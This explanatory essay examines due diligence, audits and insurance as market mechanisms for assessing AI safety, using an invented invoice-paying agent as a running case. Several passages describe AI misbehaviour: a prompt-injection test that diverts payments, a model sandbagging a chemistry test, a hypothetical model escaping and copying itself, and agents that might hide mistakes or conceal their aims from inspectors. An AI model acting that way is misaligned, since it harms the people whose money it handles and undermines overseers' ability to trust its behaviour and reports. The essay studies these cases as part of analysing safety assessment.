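# Paid technical due diligence as a way of assessing AI safety

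## How a paid assessment of an AI system works

Due diligence is the investigation a party makes before investing in a company, buying it or insuring something. Technical due diligence is the part that examines the technology, and investors and acquirers often hire a consultancy to do it. For an AI system, the consultants may read the company's test records, question its engineers and run trials on the model. The client wants to know whether the system does what the seller promises and how much money the client could lose if the system fails. Some of these questions overlap with those of AI safety researchers, so the practice has attracted attention as a possible way to judge AI safety.

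*Financial Due Diligence* (2024), a guideline from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), defines due diligence as "a robust, objective enquiry". Advisers divide the enquiry by subject. Financial due diligence covers earnings, cash flows, assets and liabilities. Legal due diligence covers contracts, lawsuits and compliance, and operational due diligence covers how the business runs from day to day. Among accountants, "technical" due diligence has an older meaning, which ICAEW illustrates with the estimation of mineral reserves before a mining deal. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) applies the term to technology companies, where the reviewer assesses how distinctive the technology is, how soon it might become obsolete and, for AI, how good the models and data are. The paper places algorithmic bias under legal due diligence and risk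 management under operational, so three teams of advisers may each assess only part of a single AI system's safety.

### Audits, evaluations, certificates and ratings

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" for any effort, however rigorous, to determine the properties of an AI system or its developer. An evaluation measures or characterises those properties. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party, which gives others assurance that a company's claims are true or that the company meets a standard.

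ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for this kind of work, defines certification as attestation by a third party, meaning a formal statement that something fulfils specified requirements. Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces this definition. A rating places companies or products on a scale, as credit agencies do with debt.

| | Who commissions it | Who usually pays | Against what standard | Who reads the result |
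|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical due diligence | The party about to commit money, or sometimes the seller | The same party | The client's own questions | The client, and any lenders or insurers it admits |
| Audit | The company under examination, or an authority | The company under examination | The company's claims or an outside standard | Investors, customers and regulators, often in summary |
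| Evaluation | A developer, a government institute or a researcher | Whoever commissions it | The measure built into the test, often with no pass mark | Anyone from the developer's staff to the public |
| Certification | The company that wants the certificate | That company | The requirements of a standard or scheme | Anyone to whom the company shows the certificate |
| Rating | The rating body, or the company it rates | Subscribers, donors or that company | The rating body's own scale | Subscribers or the public |

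A seller may commission a report itself to spare several bidders the same work. ICAEW calls this vendor due diligence, and the advisers typically accept a duty of care towards whoever buys the company. A certificate may cover less than a reader assumes. If it covers a management system, such as a company's procedures for information security, it is not evidence of how an AI model behaves. IAF's *What is certification* (2021), an explainer from the former International Accreditation Forum, gives management systems as the usual subject of certification.

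For safety, the most important distinction is between due diligence and an audit. ICAEW explains that reviewers doing financial due diligence tend not to trace figures back to invoices and bank statements, because of the time and expense, and that they give no formal opinion on whether the information is accurate or complete. They rely largely on what management tells them, while looking for inconsistencies. A reviewer who treats an AI company's test results the same way may find them coherent without rerunning any tests. The ISO vocabulary has a word for a company's statement about itself (declaration) and one for an outsider's (certification) but, according to a note in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, none for a statement by the second party, which in a deal is the buyer's side.

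### One engagement, step by step

Tallow Street, an invented company, sells mid-sized manufacturers an AI agent (a program that acts on its own through other software). The agent reads suppliers' invoices and pays them from the customer's bank account. It runs on a language model that Tallow Street rents from a large developer and a small fraud-detection model that Tallow Street trained itself. A private equity fund has offered $80 million for the whole company and hired a consultancy to examine the technology.

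The work begins with a scope letter (ICAEW calls it an engagement letter), a contract that lists what the consultancy will examine. The consultancy can advise on the list, but the client is responsible for it, including any omissions. This fund asks whether the fraud model performs as advertised, whether customers' bank details are secure and whether the software could handle ten times the volume, but not whether the agent would conceal a mistaken payment. The fund allows four weeks, which seems an ordinary length. ICAEW's *Commercial Due Diligence* (2025), a companion guideline, gives three to six weeks as typical for studies of markets and business plans. A fund with less time could order a "red flag" review, which is limited to problems serious enough to stop the deal.

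Tallow Street then opens a data room, an online store of confidential documents that keeps a record of everything it shares. Tobey, Fulton and Darling (2025), lawyers at DLA Piper, advise buyers in their guide *Digital Diligence* to request AI documents including model cards (short descriptions of a model's purpose, performance and limits), internal risk assessments, test results, earlier audits and summaries of the training data. They also advise buyers to treat missing documents as a finding, since their absence points to immature management of the AI. If the buyer were a competitor, Tallow Street could restrict the most sensitive files to a "clean team", a few advisers who report their conclusions to the client but not the underlying detail.

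Interviews come next or happen at the same time. Tobey and colleagues find that talking to a company's engineers can reveal known faults and past incidents, and can take less effort than reading documents. The *AI Due Diligence Framework* (2026), from UT Ventures at the University of Tennessee, includes sample questions about which actions an agent can take without human approval, how fast the company can undo a wrong transaction, and how long it would need to produce the full decision trail behind one output. Tallow Street's chief engineer answers that the agent makes payments under $5,000 without human approval, and that the company recovers about half of all mistaken payments and deletes its logs after thirty days.

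The consultants also read a sample of the code and run two tests. In the first, the fraud model catches 84 per cent of the fakes among invoices that Tallow Street's engineers have never seen, compared with 96 per cent in the sales material. Some invoices in the company's own test set were also in the training data. In the second, the consultants hide instructions in the text of 200 invoices, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent follows the instructions in three cases and pays the wrong account.

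Many real engagements would not go this far. In Tobey and colleagues' approach, the buyer mostly asks for evidence of the target's own testing. Some hands-on work also has a commercial purpose. In *New Diligence Challenge*, the consultancy Bain describes building a prototype to find out how easily rivals could challenge an AI healthcare company.

The final report lists the findings and what each means for the deal. The weaker fraud model lowers the revenue forecast. The three diverted payments point to future claims from customers, which would be hard to contest with only thirty days of logs. The fund cuts its offer to $75 million and makes the deal conditional on a lower limit on the payments the agent can make unaided. It also requires a representation that Tallow Street knows of no other successful attack. A representation is a statement of fact in the contract, and the seller is liable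 if it proves false. The manufacturers whose bank accounts the agent controls do not see the report.

### Minority investors and insurers

The fund was buying the whole company and would have inherited all of its problems. For such deals, Tobey and colleagues expect a comprehensive review of every AI asset, system and practice. An investor who takes a minority stake may look into a few specific concerns and rely on representations and continuing promises for the rest. If the fund had been buying only a tenth of Tallow Street, it might have skipped the prompt-injection test and asked the founders to state in the contract that the agent was secure. ICAEW also observes that the value of an early-stage deal often does not justify a full investigation. AKF Partners, a consultancy, advises minority growth investors to concentrate on whether the company is ready to expand.

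An insurer, which acquires no part of the company, needs to know how often the system will fail and what the failures will cost. It expresses its judgement by setting a premium, limiting the cover or refusing it. The reinsurer Munich Re, which issued its first AI policy in 2018, describes a two-step method in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its specialists first examine how the client builds and maintains the model, looking for hazards such as unrepresentative training data. They then use historical performance data to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. The model's quality and stability determine the premium. For Tallow Street, two years of payment records would probably count for more than the source code. The method suits errors that happen often enough to leave a record, not kinds of failure that have never happened.

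The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, reports that some insurers now examine a client's AI systems and governance before granting cover, a process it likens to a technical audit. Others take part in a deal without examining the technology themselves. An insurer that sells cover against false statements by the seller will often ask to read the buyer's report. According to ICAEW, the insurer normally reads it on "non-reliance" terms, under which the report's writers accept no duty of care towards the insurer.

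### What an alignment evaluation tests

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system pursues the aims its developers intend, including when it could gain by deceiving them. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, distinguishes capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do when someone directs it, from propensity evaluations, which measure what it tends to do by default. Many people call propensity evaluations "alignment evaluations". *The case for evaluating model behaviors* gives examples of what they can measure, such as how often a model agrees with a user who has the facts wrong, and how often it games a programming test by writing the expected answers into its code.

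An alignment test differs greatly from the tests a buyer usually orders for a system such as an invoice-paying agent. An accuracy test counts the amounts the agent misreads. A security test measures whether an outsider can hijack it or steal the data it handles. A bias test compares its error rates across groups, for instance whether it wrongly flags foreign suppliers more often than domestic ones. A legal review compares the company's practices with its obligations. To test alignment, an evaluator would build a situation in which the agent has a reason to be dishonest. For example, the agent is told to keep its error rate below one per cent, has just made a mistaken payment that takes it over that limit, and has permission to edit the log. The evaluator would then check whether it records the mistake. An agent could do well on accuracy, security, bias and legal compliance and still alter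 the log, because none of those tests gives it both a reason and an opportunity to do so.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, places AI failures on a spectrum in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. At one end are ordinary errors, such as invented facts, which are failures of reliability but can still do serious harm. Further along are models that conceal information, or break one instruction to satisfy another, because doing so advances a goal. At the far end would be a model with a lasting objective incompatible with human control, which no study has demonstrated in a deployed model.

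*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) is a worked example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It tested whether four models from Anthropic and OpenAI would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants inside an AI company. A second AI model played the human users and simulated the software tools' responses. It could rewind the conversation and try another approach if the model under test refused or said it was being tested. The scenarios varied in the purpose of the research, the task, whether the research would change the tested model itself, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. An AI grader flagged possible sabotage, and people read a subset of the flagged transcripts.

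Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, and every flag they checked was a false alarm. Two of the Claude models often refused openly to help with research they objected to, such as work that would reduce models' autonomy. The researchers treat the result as initial evidence only, because a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it would not be caught. They also measured how well the models could recognise a test. On everyday coding tasks the models could barely tell the simulation from records of real use, but the sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests to them. Without prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5 per cent of cases, and in 36.3 per cent when it reasoned before answering. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 the figures were 12.7 and 17.1 per cent. UK AISI has since expanded the method and applied it to later Claude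 models before their release. One new test starts a model partway through an act of sabotage to see whether it continues.

A model that recognises it is being tested may change its behaviour. CSIS recounts an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which a model taking a chemistry test came across a note saying it would not be deployed if it scored too well. The model reasoned that it should get some answers wrong on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. An ordinary accuracy test does not protect against this, because the tester assumes the answers are the system's best effort.

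### In what sense the channel is informal

Lawyers draft the contracts for due diligence, and ICAEW points out that directors and investors have a duty to act prudently and need to be able to show that they made proper enquiries. The process is nevertheless informal in that, for most deals, no law prescribes what an enquiry into an AI system must contain, no agreed public standard defines a satisfactory answer, and the parties rarely publish what they find. Even the commercial due diligence report that a company commissions before listing its shares on a stock exchange usually stays private. Whether anyone tests for alignment therefore depends on how much the client cares about the question and what it is willing to pay for.

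This also happens outside deals. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI developers that give outside testers access to non-public information typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

People hold three positions on what paid assessment could contribute to AI safety. Tomei and colleagues argue that it can make AI safer because investors and insurers who examine risk give developers a financial reason to reduce it, though they do not claim that markets are enough on their own. Opponents argue that it would weaken safety evaluation, because people would come to treat reports written to inform a transaction as evidence that a system is safe. A third position, close to what Brundage and colleagues propose, is that paid assessment can work only if investors and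 insurers base it on separate audits by accredited specialists.

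## The case that investors and insurers can make AI safer

Tomei and colleagues base their case on the leverage that investors and insurers have over companies. A company that ignores them may lose money or cover it cannot operate without, while one that ignores a researcher's warning may lose nothing. They describe four kinds of "market governance", meaning processes that influence companies through financial incentives. Insurance spreads risk, auditing reveals information, procurement spreads a large customer's requirements among its suppliers, and due diligence directs capital. None of the four needs a regulator to enforce it, since a company that does badly pays a higher premium, loses a contract or raises less money.

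Tomei and colleagues expect a developer that can show lower risk to win customers as well as capital. Many large companies hesitate to adopt AI because they cannot measure its risks. The developer's competitors would then have a reason to copy it.

### What a check is worth to an investor

The argument rests on a formula for how investors value something uncertain:

risk-adjusted value = expected value − (risk aversion × standard deviation)

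The expected value is the average return across all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. The standard deviation measures how widely the outcomes spread around that average. Risk aversion measures how much the investor dislikes that spread.

Suppose an investor expects a stake in an AI company to be worth $100 million, with a standard deviation of $40 million, and has a risk aversion of 0.5. The stake is worth 100 − (0.5 × 40), or $80 million, to that investor. If a technical check and the fixes it prompts cut the standard deviation to $20 million, the value rises to $90 million. The investor should be willing to pay up to $10 million for the check and the fixes together. A seller can do the same calculation and make the fixes before looking for a buyer.

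However, a check can narrow the spread either because the company repairs its system or because the consultants find out how well it already works. Both count equally in the formula, but only the repair makes anyone safer, since the consultants' finding improves the investor's forecast without changing the system.

Risk aversion can also change with how much the investor knows. Tomei and colleagues model it as λ₀ × e^(s × I), where λ₀ is the investor's risk aversion with full information, I is the size of the information gap, and s is the investor's reaction to that gap. The gap makes an investor more cautious if s is positive and bolder if s is negative, as can happen when a technology is fashionable. With their illustrative s values of +0.5 and −0.5 and a gap of 1, the example's risk aversion of 0.5 rises to about 0.82 or falls to about 0.30. If risk aversion stayed at that level, the cautious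 investor would pay up to about $16 million for the same check and fixes, and the bold one only about $6 million. Demand for checks would then be weakest in a boom, when investors are most likely to overlook a problem.

Tomei and colleagues propose standardised disclosure. Developers would report, for example, how much computing power they devote to safety work each quarter, how often they attack their own models to find weaknesses, and what those attacks reveal. Common measures would let investors without AI expertise compare companies and make "safety washing" (a show of safety without the substance) harder. Tomei and colleagues would require less of startups, because the cost of compliance can turn a startup's profit into a loss.

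They also point out that the formula's expected value covers only the investor's private returns, so harm to other people counts only if someone explicitly adds it. For example, a further fix might cost $12 million, add $10 million to the value of the stake and spare outsiders $30 million of expected harm. The fix is plainly worth making, but an investor who follows the formula would turn it down. The standard deviation may not fully capture even some costs that do reach the company, such as fines and lawsuits.

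Tomei and colleagues count about $33 trillion in hedge funds, private equity, sovereign wealth funds and American pension funds. Using 1 per cent of that to reward responsible AI would mean $330 billion, compared with the $46 million that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023. They concede that the two figures are not comparable. Most of the money invested in a responsible AI company would pay for its products, not for safety research. The larger figure is better read as a measure of how much pressure investors could apply.

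### What investors did at BP

As evidence that investors do apply such pressure, Tomei and colleagues cite the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, which released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The oil company BP paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and legal settlements, and its market value fell by $105 billion, or 55 per cent. In their account, investors then forced BP to disclose its liabilities and risks in full. BP improved its safety procedures and began to put $5 billion a year into renewable energy.

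The order of events weakens the BP example, because shareholders had at least as much at stake before the disaster as after it, and their scrutiny did not prevent it. The later reforms are also hard to credit to investors alone, since BP faced enormous legal costs at the same time. And moving into renewable energy changes a company's business more than it changes the safety of its drilling.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) gives a reason investors might miss such a danger. Managers usually hold a post for only a few years and must satisfy investors every quarter, so they struggle to prioritize accidents that may not happen for decades. Trout draws this from sociological research on industrial disasters, including work on BP itself. If this is right, investor pressure can make a rare catastrophe more likely.

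Tomei and colleagues give a less dramatic example that better supports their argument. When insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in areas prone to natural disasters, owners replaced roofs and made other improvements to get better terms. The higher premiums gave them a reason to act before a storm damaged their buildings, because they were already paying for the risk.

### When insurance reduces harm

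Insurance can also make people careless, and economists have argued for decades about which effect is stronger. Trout's paper is an attempt to work out when each one prevails. Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that develops standards, audits and insurance for AI, and therefore has a professional interest in the answer. AIUC did not fund the research, which Trout finished before joining.

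The model begins with an ideal world in which every company takes the efficient amount of care, meaning it spends on precautions until another dollar would prevent only a dollar's worth of harm. Real companies depart from this because of what Trout calls background distortions. A company may be judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. It may also be racing a competitor, counting on a government bailout or run by optimists. Insurance adds moral hazard, because a company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them.

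An insurer can push its customers to take more care by leaving them part of each loss, inspecting them, charging safer customers less, making precautions a condition of cover and refusing claims from those who break the terms. Some insurers also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

Suppose the efficient amount for an AI developer to spend on safety is $10 million a year, but distorted incentives lead it to spend only $6 million. Once insured, the developer cuts its spending to $4 million. If the insurer's inspections and conditions then raise spending to $8 million, the insurance has reduced harm, but if they raise it only to $5 million, the insurance has increased harm. Insurance cannot improve on a company that already takes efficient care, so Trout looks for the activities where incentives are most distorted before insurance.

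The textbook distortion is judgment-proofness, where a developer can owe more in damages than it is able to pay. Suppose a developer has assets of $200 million and a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year, but the developer cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $2 million. It would not spend $5 million on a precaution that removed the danger completely. An insurer responsible for the whole $2 billion would need to charge at least $20 million a year, and if it dropped the charge for developers that took the precaution, an insured developer would save money by spending the $5 million. But the developer would not buy this policy by choice, because it would be paying $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $2 million. This is the usual argument for compulsory insurance, and Trout cites research on environmental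 damage in which compulsory cover improved outcomes.

Trout expected judgment-proofness to be the main problem among leading AI developers too, but found that it probably is not. The test was whether a developer could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that any company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many startups would have failed the test, but OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money from investors. These assessments date from 2025, when Trout put Anthropic's annual revenue at about $2 billion. That revenue has since grown many times over. Trout also doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if the law made their companies hold $20 billion in cash at all times, and concludes that other distortions matter more.

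### Why Trout expects most from catastrophic risks

Most everyday AI failures hurt customers, who can leave. A chatbot that invents facts loses business, so its developer already has a strong reason to fix it, and an insurer can add relatively little. Trout sees far more room for improvement with rare accidents that cause more than $100 million of damage to people who never bought the product. One example in the paper is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

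Competition does little to prevent an accident like that. Leading developers are racing for a market that they expect to be enormous, and work on a danger that has never materialised does not help them win it. Much safety research also benefits rivals who did not pay for it. Because the industry shares a reputation, one company's disaster could turn the public against every developer, as the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 turned the public against American nuclear power. Yet each company would prefer that the others paid to prevent it. Young, fast-growing companies also tend to be overconfident, and the developer most willing to rush ahead may well be the one that most underestimates the risk.

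Insurers are better placed in several ways. They do not care which developer wins the race. European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in two hundred, so they have to think about rare events. When policies are large, they also have to study the causes of accidents in advance and inspect their customers. Insurers can learn the risks of a new market from claims on small policies, but they cannot afford to learn from a $2 billion loss. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for frequent, minor pollution has had weak or harmful effects, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced damage.

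Nobody has data on AI catastrophes, which is an obvious difficulty for insurers. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) responds by pointing to nuclear power, where insurers also had very little data. In the 1970s they estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one for every 20,000. Insurers do much worse with dangers they have not thought of, such as terrorism on the scale of the September 2001 attacks, so Trout wants them to work through disaster scenarios deliberately.

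Even a crude premium, based on little more than a developer's size and how widely it deploys its models, would discourage reckless expansion, but it would not reward a developer for being more careful than its rivals. To do that, the insurer must be able to tell a safe system from a dangerous one. Trout points out that testers can attack an AI system cheaply, which nobody could do to a nuclear plant, and expects fewer intelligent adversaries than in cyber insurance, except for AI systems that scheme against their creators. Alignment evaluations look for exactly such systems, but a model that hides its aims from its developer could also hide them from the insurer's inspector.

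An insurer might nevertheless have good reason to pay for such evaluations. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) treats misalignment as a separate kind of failure, in which a system can do its task but has aims that conflict with the user's. According to the report, liability for it will generally fall on the companies that develop and provide the system, and the harm may grow over time because capabilities have advanced faster than alignment. Those companies' insurers would take on that risk. Some of the report's authors work for the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa or its research laboratory.

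No insurer can pay for human extinction, as Trout acknowledges, but the hope is that preventing lesser catastrophes would also make extinction less likely.

### A mandate and a mutual

Trout does not expect this insurance to appear on its own, because overconfident developers will not buy enough of it and insurers do not want to sell it. Insurers' existing policies almost always exclude losses from nuclear or radiological harm and from the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout therefore wants the law to require it.

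| | Poor mandate | Better mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and the businesses that use their models | The few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide range, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes, with no exclusions for them |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including one the developer owns | Only independent insurers with a high financial rating |

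The last row matters most for the largest companies. Many big corporations own a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive would technically satisfy the law, but it is not independent of the developer and has no reason to restrain it.

The better mandate may require cover that nobody will sell. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a policy of a few hundred million dollars would cost 6 to 10 per cent of its limit each year, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. Insurers would probably not offer policies much above $500 million. Trout would prefer a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. The developers would insure one another, so each would have a reason to watch the rest. A mutual that covered the whole industry would also keep the full benefit of any safety research it paid for. Trout expects it to favour work on controlling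 untrustworthy AI agents and on tests for dangerous capabilities, but not on entirely new ways of building AI. If the developers would not cooperate, the government could make insurers provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

American nuclear power has both arrangements. A plant operator must belong to an industry body that inspects plants in order to buy a policy from the industry's mutual, and the inspection results affect the premium. Trout regards this as one of the best examples of an industry policing itself, but acknowledges that the government's power to revoke licences helps keep the system working. The operators set up the system only after the Three Mile Island accident. They already had liability insurance at the time, from an ordinary insurer rather than a mutual, which Trout takes as a point in favour of mutuals. The accident also shows that a specialist insurer with a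 strong interest in safety can fail to prevent the kind of accident it was created to cover.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which supported Trout's research, also hosts a more hopeful forecast of supply, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. It puts cover in the billions within reach by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates, and warns that AI is currently becoming harder to insure. All of this is quite different from the private, voluntary assessments that buyers order today. Trout's case for insurance is strongest where the law would require developers to buy it, and weakest for the small and medium product failures that new AI policies mostly cover.

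### Fire insurance and car insurance

In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist use history to make a more optimistic version of the argument. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded America's first mutual fire insurer in Philadelphia, a crowded city of wooden houses that often burned. The insurer encouraged people to build in brick, spread advice on preventing fires and improved the firefighters' equipment. When electricity brought new fire hazards, insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to study them and certify products. In 1959 car insurers set up an institute for road safety, nearly a decade before the federal government acted. The institute later rated how well cars protected people in a crash and campaigned for airbags.

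Fire insurance illustrates the economic logic. A homeowner who builds in brick also protects the neighbours, but they don't pay for that protection. An insurer that covers the whole street pays out less when fewer houses burn, so it has reason to fund precautions that no single owner would. An insurer of several AI developers could have the same reason to fund safety research.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement insurers caused. Trout and colleagues credit the car insurers' institute with contributing to a 90 per cent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but the institute opened when the century was more than half over. Insurers lobbied for a law on airbags because they didn't have enough influence to put one in every car themselves. Trout's longer paper describes such cooperation between insurers as the exception. Fires and car crashes are also common, so an insurer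 soon finds out whether a precaution works. An insurer of AI catastrophes might collect premiums for decades without learning whether its inspections made any difference.

All three authors have ties to AIUC. Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist are among its founders, and Trout was a consultant to it when the article appeared. Dattani also sits on the board of METR, which evaluates AI models. Kvist used to work at Anthropic and sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety. The article presents AIUC's standards, audits and risk models as what the insurance market still lacks, so it is partly an argument for their own product.

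CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurance often acts as a private regulator, and that business customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers who cannot prove they are insured. An insurer could therefore put pressure on a company like Tallow Street without any mandate. For instance, if manufacturers would not sign contracts with the company until it was insured, the insurer could require it to limit the payments its agent makes on its own. But this pressure applies only to the harms that customers want insured, and customers have little reason to ask about harm to strangers.

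## The case that paid assessment would dilute safety evaluation

Sceptics fear that paid assessment would displace more thorough safety evaluation. If a quick check satisfies investors, insurers and customers, an AI company has little reason to submit to a demanding one, and people may trust its system more than the check justifies. The main evidence for this view comes from cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking and data theft. Insurers have sold it for more than twenty years, and governments once hoped that it would make computer systems more secure.

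Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, trace cyber insurance to a 2002 California law that required companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen. Customers sued, and insurers began to cover the legal costs. By 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security was asking experts how to expand the market. Supporters hoped insurers would learn from claims which protections worked, give discounts to companies that adopted them, and update their requirements every year, while a government might take years to pass one regulation. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff find that it mostly helped companies pay for attacks and avoid liability, and did little to prevent attacks. They expect similar results from AI insurance.

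The dispute over whether insurers act as regulators predates AI. Trout calls the claim that they do the "regulation thesis", a term from Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who doubt it. Doubters cite insurers that charged too little to win market share, and insurers that encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information. They also suspect that even diligent inspections do little more than offset moral hazard.

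### Why cyber insurers could not tell who was safe

Cyber insurers started with very little data. The law made companies report thefts of personal data but few other attacks, and most companies kept the rest quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Attackers also changed their methods, so old records were of little use for predicting new attacks. In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment, rose so suddenly that insurers doubled or tripled many clients' premiums (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*).

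AI may leave even fewer traces. If a criminal uses a language model to write malware, the victim's insurer may never find out that AI was involved. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, because crashes are frequent and hard to hide. They also accept that insurers can price narrow guarantees of a model's performance, like those Munich Re sells.

Insurers had just as much trouble judging individual clients. Most relied on long questionnaires about things like whether a company encrypted its data or required a second proof of identity at login. A company could truthfully answer yes and still have encrypted the data badly or left some old accounts unprotected. Similarly, if an AI insurer asked Tallow Street whether a person reviews payments, the company could answer yes because staff approve everything above $5,000. The insurer would not learn from that answer that instructions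 hidden in an invoice can make the agent pay the wrong account.

Large clients often answered insurers' questions by phone instead of filling in a form. Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market for *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* The underwriters described calls in which several insurers questioned a client together and some questions went unanswered. Brokers, who find insurance for clients, tended to steer them towards the insurers that asked the fewest questions. A broker usually earns a percentage of the premium, so negotiating broad cover with few conditions pays better than finding a cheaper policy with strict ones.

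*The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* (2006) describes insurers who thoroughly examined a client's premises, networks and procedures before offering cover. By 2020, underwriting looked more relaxed. A participant in *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) said that insurers often accepted any risk that was not clearly unacceptable and added some protective measures to win the business. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar pressure on AI insurers, even those that hire technical firms to do the checking.

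If an insurer cannot measure safety, it must base its prices on something else. Schwarcz and Wolff find that most cyber premiums depend on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improves its security pays about the same as before. This may be too sweeping, since *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) reports that American insurers' filed pricing schemes took account of security controls, although the insurers often relied on the client's own description of them. Woods and Moore cite a larger study of such filings, in which 45 per cent of the pricing formulas ignored security. Where discounts existed, they were usually far smaller than the cost of the protection that earned them.

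Insurers also rarely made security a binding condition. In one unusual case, an insurer refused to pay Cottage Health System, whose computers still had factory settings and lacked security updates, although it had stated otherwise in its application. According to Woods and Moore, many people in the market thought the client should have negotiated the security terms out of the contract.

Stricter conditions would have helped only if insurers had known what to require, but they had little evidence about which protections worked best. There is even less agreement on this for AI. Most experts favour audits, testing and transparency, but an insurer needs to know which test to demand and what result should worry it.

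The last difficulty is that one event can cause losses for many clients at once. Insurers normally spread their risks across regions and industries, but an attack on Windows or Amazon's cloud service could affect clients in all of them. AI has the same weakness, because thousands of companies rent models from a few developers. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times, as reported in AI Central's *The coverage gap*, that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not price a fault in one popular model that produced thousands of claims at the same time. Cyber insurers responded to this kind of danger by limiting how much cover they sold and excluding some catastrophes, and an insurer has no financial reason to inspect a client for a danger it has excluded.

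### How insurers can cut liability without cutting risk

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurers trying to reduce their payouts did more to make it harder for victims to win in court than to prevent attacks. American law generally keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential and can extend that protection to specialists the lawyer hires, so companies often let a lawyer run the investigation after an attack.

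*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examined the consequences of legal privilege through more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's security, and increasingly told them not to write a final report. Some lawyers restricted the investigators' contact with the client's staff. Several investigators said their business depended on pleasing the law firms that hired them.

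Insurers almost never received written findings from these investigations, even though they paid for them. They usually got a phone call from the lawyer, and one insurer compared the process to "a game of telephone". Most accepted this because they would also have to pay if a victim used the findings to win a lawsuit. Some worried about losing clients, and others did not know how to read a technical report. One underwriter, who rebuilt a pricing model after the ransomware losses of 2020, admitted that the changes came "from my understanding and not from real data".

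Suppose Tallow Street's AI agent pays $2 million into criminals' accounts. Its insurer sends a lawyer, who hires investigators and tells them to put nothing in writing. That may well reduce what Tallow Street owes its customers. But the insurer does not learn which safeguard failed, so it asks the next client the same questions, and other companies keep selling agents with the same weakness.

Trout, who is otherwise more optimistic about insurance, concedes this problem and sees public policy as the only real remedy. Trout recommends disclosure rules, and liability that does not depend on proving negligence, so that companies gain less by hiding evidence of negligence. American workplaces provide a precedent. After the law made employers responsible for injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945.

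Contracts can also force companies to share what they learn. A business that loses customers' credit card data must let in an investigator certified by the card industry, and the findings go to the industry's standards council. When Schwarcz and colleagues did their interviews, at least one cyber insurer had drafted a policy that would give it similar access, but was not yet pressing clients to accept it.

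### The dilution argument

The history of cyber insurance suggests a more general argument about paid assessments. Buyers cannot tell a deep evaluation from a shallow one, so they choose the shallow one because it is cheaper and quicker, and the firms that do careful work lose business. Eventually people treat the shallow evaluation as evidence of safety because it has the same name as the deep one.

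Lukasz Szpruch, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, gave a similar warning at a panel held by techUK, a British trade association, in February 2026. According to the summary in *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation* (Buckley, 2026), Szpruch expects that without standards for rigorous audits of AI systems, outside assessment will become a box-ticking exercise in which firms compete on price. He thinks the insurance market might establish such standards.

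Suppose the fund that wants to buy Tallow Street receives two offers to check whether the agent is honest. One consultancy would charge $20,000 to spend a week reading documents and interviewing engineers. The other would charge $200,000 to spend two months building situations in which the agent could gain by hiding a mistake. Either might report that it found no sign of deception.

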